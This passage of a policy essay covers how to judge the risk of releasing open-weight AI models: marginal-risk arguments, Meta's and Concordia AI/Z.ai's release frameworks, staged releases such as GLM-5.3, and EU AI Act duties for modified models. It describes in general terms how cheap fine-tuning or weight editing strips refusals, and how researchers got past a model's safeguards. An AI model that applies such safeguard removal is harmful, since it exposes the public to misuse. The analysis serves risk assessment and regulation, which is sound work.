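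The periodic reviews that Tse and colleagues call for can stop only the next release, so they have to happen while the best available derivatives are still well below T. Somebody also has to assess the combined risk from all models, because each developer knows what its own model adds but none is responsible for the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

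Tse and colleagues would also scale testing to a model's position relative to the closed frontier, with the most intensive tests for models beyond it and lighter ones for models well below it. This saves effort on weak models, but if the frontier moves fast, a dangerous model could be well below it and get only the lighter tests. Their framework also suspends the release of any model that crosses an absolute red line, but the lighter tests would have to be good enough to detect the crossing.

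### If an equal model is already public

A risk ceiling would still block a model's release after another developer has released one with equally dangerous derivatives. Withholding the second model deprives legitimate users of its benefits, while attackers can download the first. If the two models really are equivalent, this is a strong argument for release.

To argue that a release adds little risk to what is already available, the developer has to show that the models are equivalent. Williams and colleagues explain that companies struggle to assess a competitor's model, partly because public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated. They are mainly concerned with closed models. A developer that cites an open-weight rival has much less excuse, since it can fine-tune the rival and run the same tests on it.

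Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for a second model with the same scores as an existing one to leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A famous company's release may reach people who had never heard of an obscure model with the same abilities. A smaller model may also be much easier to run, even if it scores no higher.

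The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a model gives dangerous advice to people in distress, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second model that gives the same advice to other users harms more people.

Judging a model only by the risk it adds also raises a moral objection. The post *marginal risk is bs* says that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an excuse, but that most people probably wouldn't accept it from someone putting everyone's lives at risk. It also calls the reasoning anti-cooperative, because developers should be agreeing not to build models with unacceptable risks. If two companies have equally dangerous models, the first to publish adds almost all the risk, and the second can say it added almost none. This gives each company a reason to wait for the other to publish first, and no reason to help prevent that release.

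Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that taking precautions would have made no difference, but the worker falls ill because none of the owners took any.

These objections show that an estimate of low marginal risk can be accurate for one model and still be a poor basis for release decisions across a whole industry. They do not show that withholding a particular model would prevent much harm. A safety case can report ΔH and the absolute level of H_new separately, so that readers can see whether a model adds little risk because it is weak or because dangerous models are already common.

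### Weighing the addition against the benefits

A model with great benefits may justify more added risk than one that offers nothing new, for which even a small addition may be too much. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is an incomplete basis for release decisions, because it has no way to weigh risks against benefits or to account for what is lost by withholding a model.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt attempted such a calculation for open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that publishing them would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability, and he stresses that this number is very uncertain. Most of those deaths come from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which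 he says killed about 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires roughly three times that increase, or some chance of much worse pandemics.

If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the expected loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that much larger than those of offering the same model through an API. If those were the only benefits, he would think it worth withholding the weights once a model reached this level.

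He still thinks that publication at this level would probably do more good than harm, because he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. He expects open weights to reduce that risk by enough to outweigh the deaths, because they allow more people to do safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He is unsure of this benefit, so he would not campaign for such releases, but he would not campaign against them either. His view would probably change once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, survive and copy themselves without human help, or greatly speed up research on new biological weapons.

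The argument depends on the 30% figure. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate of deaths should oppose publication at the earlier level if they think a takeover is very unlikely or doubt that open weights help safety research much. Greenblatt says this benefit to research would be far smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

His estimate of 100,000 deaths a year also applies to open models of this kind as a group. A single developer that withholds its model prevents only the deaths that would have occurred before somebody else published an equal one. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss. If an equal model would appear six weeks later anyway, withholding prevents about 100,000 × 6/52, or 11,500, expected deaths. This is a small part of the yearly total,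 but still a large harm to weigh against the benefit of publishing six weeks sooner.

Much of the argument for publishing models with cyber capabilities is that they help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, replies that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

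Developers should measure the benefit to defenders the same way as the risk, by counting only what the release adds. A security team that has used a stronger closed model for six months gains less from an open one than a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company. Attackers gain most if safeguards on closed models had kept them from getting similar help.

A developer can also give defenders access before releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A head start lowers the added risk if defenders use it to find and repair flaws. How long it should last depends on how quickly the slowest important users, such as hospitals, can install the repairs.

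## What developers promise and what they do

Many frontier developers have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. These frontier safety frameworks became common after the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. James Zhang, in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them as nested if-then commitments. The company sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities and says in advance what it will do if a model reaches it. It might limit the model to verified users or not release it publicly, as Anthropic decided with Mythos because of the model's hacking ability.

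A company that publishes a model's weights has to apply these rules before release, so the rules need to specify which version of the model the company tests and what kind of attacker it assumes.

### Meta's rules for open release

In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026), Meta promises that if it is considering publishing a model's weights, it will train the model on dangerous subjects to try to find the upper limit of its abilities. It promises to do the same for hosted models that customers can fine-tune, so the framework also covers the weakness that researchers exposed in OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

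When Meta judges whether its safeguards for an open release are strong enough, it assumes that attackers can continue the model's training. These attackers include states and private groups, with high and low levels of skill. But Meta's framework doesn't specify how much money, compute or data any of them would have, so the training it assumes could be a few hours of fine-tuning or an effort as large as OpenAI's with gpt-oss.

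Meta sorts models into three risk levels before it considers any safeguards. A model is high risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. It is critical risk if merely continuing to develop it could contribute that much, or if it would be essential to such a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Any other model is "moderate or lower", and Meta can deploy it.

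For cyberattacks, the rating begins with simple hacking puzzles. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each, and if it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If the attempts were independent and the puzzles equally hard, a model at that limit would succeed on

1 − 0.25^(1/10) ≈ 13%

of single attempts, so this is a fairly sensitive first test. A model that does better is provisionally high risk, and Meta will not deploy it until it has taken harder tests. It stays high risk if, for example, it completes a realistic attack on a simulated corporate network without setting off standard alarms, or produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. Kimi K3's one success on a simulated corporate network doesn't show whether it would count as high risk under Meta's rules, because setting off alarms there carried no penalty.

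Meta can still deploy a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In biology, its example of an acceptable result is refusing or answering safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under typical adversarial attacks. The framework also requires safeguards to withstand attacks that are realistic for the type of release. For open weights, that includes further training, which removes ordinary refusals for a few dollars. On a strict reading, Meta could not publish the weights of a high-risk model until someone invents a much more durable safeguard, while on a looser reading, good refusal scores would be enough. The strict reading fits the text better, but Meta could remove the doubt by stating that refusals do not count towards approval of an open release.

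Another weakness of Meta's framework is its short time horizon. Meta tests models with the tools available at the time, and when it reviews the framework, it looks 12 months ahead. Published weights stay in use for much longer, but the framework sets no margin for later improvements in attack methods.

### How Meta's thresholds changed

Under the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, the company would stop developing a critical-risk model and would not release a high-risk one. According to the change log, "Stop" has become "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations".

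Another change made the framework stricter. Previously, a model generally had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to be rated high risk or critical; now it only has to contribute substantially. More models should therefore reach these levels, but fewer should have to stay unreleased once they do. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is true of the standard for reaching a threshold and of the new reporting requirements. For open weights, though, replacing a flat "do not release" with a judgement about safeguards loosens the framework considerably, because attackers can remove the safeguards.

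Meta also uses two baselines. It lists a catastrophe only if people could not already cause it, on the same scale or at the same cost, without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release doesn't raise that baseline. But in its uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, the comparison group can use existing AI models. A new open model might add little in such a study because equally dangerous models are already available, even though it would contribute substantially to a catastrophe by the first baseline. Meta's preparedness reports, which explain its decisions to deploy models, should therefore state which baseline the company used.

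### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework specifically for open-weight models. It is a companion to a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, much of which assumes that the developer can check users' identities, filter prompts and withdraw a model. Tse and colleagues go through the general framework stage by stage and replace the measures that stop working once the weights are published. They keep its red lines (unacceptable outcomes) and yellow lines (early warnings). Their framework covers misuse and accidents but, unlike Meta's, leaves out loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely.

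The framework asks developers to judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people run the model, including the rules that apply there and any oversight. With open weights it could be a hospital, a bank or a private computer that nobody monitors.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, from a criminal to a fault in the model or an operator's mistake.
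- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without safeguards. The most important abilities are bottlenecks, which decide whether an attack can succeed at all.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

To assess the threat source, the developer considers four tiers of actor.

| Tier | What these people can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and use published jailbreaks, without changing the weights |
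| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model with public tools on a single server |
| Professional teams | Carry out full fine-tuning, build agents around the model and optimise the whole system |
| Well-resourced actors | Do all this with private data, money and compute comparable to the developer's own |

The developer of a hosted model can give some of these groups access and exclude others, but published weights are available to all four at once. A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threat source and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want the developer to judge all four dimensions together, with no separate test for each.

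### Why an open model crosses the threshold sooner

Under the framework, an open-weight model reaches a danger threshold at a lower released capability than a hosted model does. One reason is that other people can improve it. Let s be the score of the released checkpoint, g the number of points that the assumed attacker can add by modifying it, and T the threshold. The worst derivative is dangerous when

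s + g ≥ T, or s ≥ T − g

If T is 60 and fine-tuning adds 15 points, a model that scores 45 at release has already reached the threshold.

No single value of g would suit every model. OpenAI's fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking scores of gpt-oss, but when Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further with all its data, the model's score on an in-house exploit test rose by 57 points. A fixed allowance large enough for Kimi K3 would have been far too strict for gpt-oss, so developers have to estimate g by fine-tuning each model.

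Tse and colleagues also argue for a lower T because wider access and the loss of control after release make the same worst-case capability likely to cause more harm. But a developer that tests a maliciously fine-tuned copy has already measured s + g, so subtracting g from T would count the effect of fine-tuning twice. In that case, the lower T should reflect only the wider access and the lack of control.

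### Three zones, without numbers

The developer uses this assessment to place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the model and its possible modifications, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through the available channels |
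| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage the release, for instance through vetted access or an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

The condition for the green zone is a derivative claim. It rules out publishing a model just because the official version refuses harmful requests.

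The yellow zone is harder to apply. Restricted access keeps the risk tolerable only while the restrictions last, so a staged release that ends with unrestricted weights needs evidence that the model has moved into the green zone. Better defences or new test results could provide that evidence, but a waiting period could not. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it. For such cases, Tse and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms check users' identities and monitor use, and that developers mark the weights so that investigators can trace derivatives. People can defeat these marks with some effort, and those who upload derivatives often omit the terms of use.

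The framework doesn't set its most important quantities: the budgets for the four tiers, the size of the reduction in the threshold and the scores for the borders between zones. It also doesn't specify how much better a society's defences must be to offset a given increase in capability. Two developers could get identical test results, apply the framework in good faith and make opposite decisions. Tse and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect developers with different tolerance for risk to reach different conclusions about the same model. They also present the framework as recommendations, and it doesn't commit Z.ai to following them with its own models.

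### Four approaches compared

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also tested modified versions of their open models. The table sets their approaches beside the two frameworks.

| Approach | Version tested | Assumed attacker | Threshold for open weights | What counts against release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework, April 2026 | Without safeguards, and after training on dangerous subjects | Can continue training; no stated budget | Same risk levels as for hosted models, with more demanding tests | High or critical risk that safeguards cannot reduce to moderate |
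| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework, November 2026 | A range of possible derivatives, including maliciously fine-tuned ones | Four tiers, up to a group as well equipped as the developer; no stated budget | Lower than for hosted models, by an unstated amount | Crossing a red line |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study, August 2025 | Without refusals, and after training in biology and hacking | Skilled team with a seven-figure compute budget | The "High" level that OpenAI also applies to closed models | Reaching "High", or adding much to what open models can do |
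| Thinking Machines Lab's release policy, July 2026 | Fine-tuned to bring out worst-case capabilities | No stated budget | No stated level | Material added risk; detailed stop conditions to follow |

All four developers cover more than the released checkpoint, but only OpenAI gave a figure for the attacker's budget, and it did so in a study of one model. Most of the other policies in Zhang's survey also described the attacker vaguely.

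Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, has had trouble showing that its models are safe enough even for hosted use. According to Zhang, the company acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next threshold with current methods might soon be difficult or impossible. An open-weight developer has to rule out the same danger for every derivative that others could make within the budget.

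### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had trained the model to do this in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners had access during the delay.

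GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Z.ai attributed GLM-5.3's gains to post-training. GLM-5.3 is an example of what a well-resourced actor can add to an existing model. A safety case for GLM-5.2 that covered only the released checkpoint would have missed this possibility, though few outsiders have Z.ai's data, skill and compute.

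The delay gave defenders some time. With the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That is about nine per project, and volunteers maintain many open-source projects, so two weeks was probably too short for many of the fixes.

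Z.ai also used the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Anthropic's researchers soon got past them in most of their tests. The delay was therefore more useful for giving defenders a head start.

A staged release gives better protection when evidence can delay or prevent the release of the weights. Thinking Machines Lab describes stages that could begin with early access for defenders, followed by fine-tuning by vetted defenders, access to the model's internals for vetted researchers, and a monitored service for the public. The last stage is publishing the weights, and the lab doesn't assume that every model will reach it. Z.ai announced at the start how long it would delay its release. It could still have postponed further, because it made the release subject to more safety evaluation, but a fixed date puts pressure on evaluators to finish on time and find nothing serious.

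Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good staged release. But they don't give the results of Z.ai's safety evaluations, say which of the framework's zones the model falls in, or explain whether the evaluations included malicious fine-tuning. If the evaluations did include it, publishing the recovery curve would help outsiders judge the release decision. The framework allows unrestricted release only for models in the green zone, where the risk is acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. Later evidence of GLM-5.3's hacking ability makes it hard to believe that the model met this standard, unless Z.ai judged society's defences to be strong.

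Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying a release. His organisation wrote the framework with Z.ai, so he isn't disinterested, but the delay is still a useful precedent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

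### Meta's two open releases

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Verdict reported that Meta had assessed it for open-weight release in every relevant category of the framework. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. If that rating describes the model before safeguards, as the framework requires, it doesn't depend on refusals, so it is relevant to a derivative claim. Glimmer was also trained on the outputs of Muse Spark, a more capable Meta model. A small model trained this way may contain more knowledge of a dangerous subject than its size suggests, so Meta was right to test it separately.

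The larger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. Meta gave it extra safety training because of the open release and concluded that it "met the thresholds our framework requires". The announcement refers to a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so Meta may have applied different rules from those of April.

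Meeting the thresholds could mean that the model's risk was moderate or lower before any safeguards, or that it was high and safety training reduced it. Only the first would be good evidence about derivatives. Meta doesn't make clear in the announcement which was the case, or whether it fine-tuned a copy for harm. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon", but people may already have thousands of copies by the time that report comes out.

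Meta expected people to modify the model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the day of release. Meta also optimised the model to run on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Running it locally makes it more useful to a hospital or small business that wants to keep its data private, but also lets an attacker run a modified version without renting chips or finding a willing host. A safety case for this model should therefore assume that attackers need much less money to run it than they would for a model that needs a data centre.

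### Voluntary promises and commercial interests

Zhang notes that safety frameworks are largely untested in the real world and that nobody knows whether companies would keep to them under pressure. He quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. Unless its framework requires evidence of safety, a company that wants to release a model can take the lack of proof that it is dangerous as permission.

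The companies reply that the science is young and that rigid rules would soon be out of date. Meta says it keeps its safeguards adaptable and will revise its tests as methods improve. Thinking Machines Lab concedes that its policy is not yet a complete release standard and plans to publish criteria for moving between stages and for stopping. These are fair reasons to update a framework, but a company can still set the attacker's budget and the decisive score for each model before testing it. If the company later changes either, it can explain why, and outsiders can judge whether the reason was scientific or commercial.

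In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues more broadly that a balance of power is the foundation of safety, and objects to the idea that the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power. This supports having capable open models in general, but it doesn't show that the derivatives of a particular model are safe, which is why Meta has a framework. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta also keeps some models closed, including Muse Wonder, which is more advanced than Muse Spark Open.

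Every company in this debate has money at stake. In Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Zuckerberg presents open models as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot and appears to criticize OpenAI and Anthropic. Open weights can win Meta users and developers who would otherwise pay those rivals. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. They therefore benefit if customers and officials see open models as dangerous. Thinking Machines Lab sells hosted fine-tuning, which is a stage in its plan for safe release.

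These interests are a reason to prefer measurements that outsiders can repeat, though they don't make any company's evidence false. Competition also makes it harder for any one developer to hold back. Zhang points out that government bodies have recognised restrictions on releasing frontier weights as one of the strongest available safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use them.

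## Laws and official guidance on modified models

A company can change its own safety framework at any time, but a law can require it to assess, before release, what others could turn its model into. A law can also specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. The European Union has the most detailed rules on both questions. California and New York rely mostly on disclosure, and China mainly regulates companies that offer AI services to the public.

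### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under their own name. The provider may be based anywhere and may give the model away. If a company uploads its weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the provider is the company, not the site.

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate other models. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with adversarial methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

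Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that free and open-source models are exempt from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities, but lose this exemption if they count as having systemic risk.

No article of the Act expressly requires developers to test derivatives. But its definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, and Recital 110 lists "the potential to remove guardrails" and the release strategy among the factors that influence the risk. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Still, with thousands of uncensored models online, a provider could hardly argue that it could not have foreseen that others would remove its model's refusals.

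The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the provider can't base that argument on safeguards. A model that would be dangerous without its refusals is therefore still classified as posing systemic risk, however reliably it refuses. Safeguards count only later, as part of how the provider manages the risk.

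These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, but they did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

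Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. Starting with discussions suits a hosted model, because its provider can correct it while they are under way. For an open-weight model, the discussions would have to take place before release to have the same effect.

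### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the Commission. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, committed to the Code. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Providers that don't sign have to show the Commission in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

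The Code addresses fine-tuning more directly than the Act does. Signatories promise safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning, and how strong those safeguards must be depends partly on how the model is released. Jailbreaks are the main concern for a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune. Once the weights are public, anyone can attempt a fine-tuning attack, and these attacks remove ordinary refusal training. A signatory whose open model has dangerous knowledge therefore can't keep this promise with refusal training alone.

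The Code also requires signatories testing for dangerous capabilities to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the people likely to misuse it could, and it names fine-tuning as one way to do so. For an open-weight model, this comes close to requiring evidence for a derivative claim. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is an example of such a test.

However, each signatory writes its own misuse scenarios, so it also chooses the attacker's budget. The Code gives a figure only for thieves. When a signatory decides how well to guard unpublished weights, it has to consider criminals comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For people who download the weights legally and fine-tune them, a signatory could assume a budget of $1,000, and the AI Office would have to argue that this was unrealistic.

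For risk assessment, the Code's definition of "model" also extends beyond the released checkpoint, and generally includes the most advanced versions, those versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A popular uncensored derivative made by someone else might qualify, because the Code counts use by "other actors". But the Commission's guidelines treat changes by outsiders separately, so the safer reading is that signatories have to test their own unrestricted version.

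Several other provisions resemble parts of a safety case:

- The signatory has to justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For open weights, such a condition might be a cheaper attack method.
- It has to leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, for tests that missed some of the model's ability, and for safeguards that people get around.
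- It has to compare the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have brought out everything the model can do. This is close to the safety gap described earlier.
- It has to give outside evaluators adequate access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and promise not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. Casper and colleagues had complained that some open-weight developers make no consistent promise of this kind.

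The reporting deadline suits open-weight models less well. A signatory normally sends this report to the AI Office by the day it releases the model, but it may take up to 15 more business days if the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. It must explain in an interim report why the risk is acceptable, but it can send the detailed test results later. By then the weights are public, so withdrawing or recalling the model, two of the Code's remedies for unacceptable risk, no longer works. Keeping the weights private at first, which the Code lists as an example of a safeguard, is much more useful.

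*Beyond the Binary* notes that the Code focuses on safeguards and documentation before release because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models afterward. The Code does suggest that developers watch software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. This would reveal a popular uncensored copy, but not one that a criminal group kept to itself.

### Comparisons with other models under the Code

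The Code also allows a limited form of the marginal claim. A signatory can skip some requirements, such as outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and nothing else about it can materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have its weights if another company made it.

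A closed model should rarely qualify as the reference for an open one, because the Code lists release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk. Two models with equal benchmark scores can therefore differ in systemic risk. The comparison also uses benchmarks that the Code calls light-weight, which could miss a model that scores no higher than the reference at release but improves much faster under fine-tuning.

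The Code also limits the effect of competitors' releases. A reference model must either predate the Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, or have been through a full risk assessment that found its risk acceptable. A developer therefore can't use a rival's open model as a reference just because the rival published it. But each newly accepted model can become a reference for the next, and signatories may disregard minor gains in capability, so these gains could still accumulate.

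Under the Code, a signatory doesn't have to follow its security commitments against theft for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that thieves would gain little from stealing it. So when one developer publishes a model's weights, other signatories may no longer have to protect the weights of their less capable models.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act allows for models that people fine-tune into new ones but doesn't fix the point at which the person who did so becomes a provider. The European Commission fills this gap in its guidelines. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses the computing power spent on the modification. The modifier becomes a provider when

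C_mod > C_original / 3

where C_mod is the compute used for the modification and C_original the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate C_original, the line is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a relative line so that it would treat large and small models alike. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and fine-tuning all of it on d tokens takes about 6Nd. The number of parameters cancels out:

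6Nd > 6ND / 3, so d > D / 3

With full fine-tuning, a modifier exceeds the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and meet the other duties for such models. However, their technical documentation only has to describe the modification and its new data.

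The Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification above it will change the systemic risk. This suggests that smaller changes are foreseeable and belong in the original provider's assessment, although the guidelines don't state that conclusion. If so, the original provider would have to consider attack budgets of up to a third of the original compute, a limit few realistic attackers come near.

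The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines and judge each case separately.

### How far below the line an attack falls

Take a model trained with 10²⁵ operations that uses 32 billion parameters for each token. The line is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose someone removes the model's refusals with 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That is 1.5 million tokens, so the run takes

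6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

The run uses less than a ten-millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. At the H100 price used earlier, and with the chips running at full speed, its compute costs about 60 cents, while a run that reached the threshold would cost about $6.8 million. Removing refusals by editing the weights directly requires no training.

Larger attacks would also stay below the threshold. *Deep Ignorance* tested attacks that fine-tuned a smaller, filtered model on 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning this model on as many tokens would take about 1/58,000 of the threshold compute. An attacker who spent $1 million on compute would reach only a seventh of the threshold.

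Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications are too small to trigger a modifier's duties. He is right that these modifiers have no duties, but the original provider still does, and only the provider can test the model before anyone else has it. A lower threshold would also do little to stop criminals, who wouldn't notify the Commission, and it would burden the many businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary work. According to the Commission's FAQ, one purpose of the high threshold is to spare these businesses.

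### Who is responsible below the line

The larger gaps concern models and modifiers that the duties on both sides do not cover. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations normally has no systemic-risk duties, even if it becomes dangerous after fine-tuning. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier capabilities without crossing a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and using much more computing power when the model runs. The AI Act's threshold does not count computing power used to run the model.

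The one-third test also leaves a gap when derivatives build on one another. It compares each modification with the original model, so several groups could each add a new skill and stay below the threshold. Hobbyists may escape the provider rules, because the Act applies those rules to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the model is free. Sharing an uncensored copy as a hobby probably does not count as commercial activity.

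The duties also depend on who does the training. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. If Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have systemic risk, Moonshot and Z.ai had to reassess that risk when they trained those models further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. Another company could have done the same training on the published weights without taking on any of a provider's duties, as long as it used less than a third of the original compute.

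Under the guidelines, responsibility for a model fine-tuned through a service depends on who controls the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the weights stay with the company that made it, so the Commission may treat that company as the modifier. The company would then be responsible for the fine-tuned version as part of its own model. This closes much of the gap in hosted fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues exposed with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

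The AI Act has a separate rule for AI systems, meaning finished products built on models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change can move a system into the Act's high-risk category, which covers sensitive uses such as some medical devices. Whoever makes that change can become the system's provider, regardless of how much compute they used. A hospital group that turned an open model into a diagnostic tool might be responsible for the tool's safety. The rule depends on the intended use, so it wouldn't normally apply to a general chatbot that someone has modified to stop refusing requests.

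The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, also has no compute threshold. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, and may have to compensate people the product injures. This gives businesses a reason to test the models they modify, but it will have little effect on criminals.

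### American state laws

California nearly required developers to consider derivatives explicitly. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer's safety plan would also have had to explain how its tests dealt with changes made after training.

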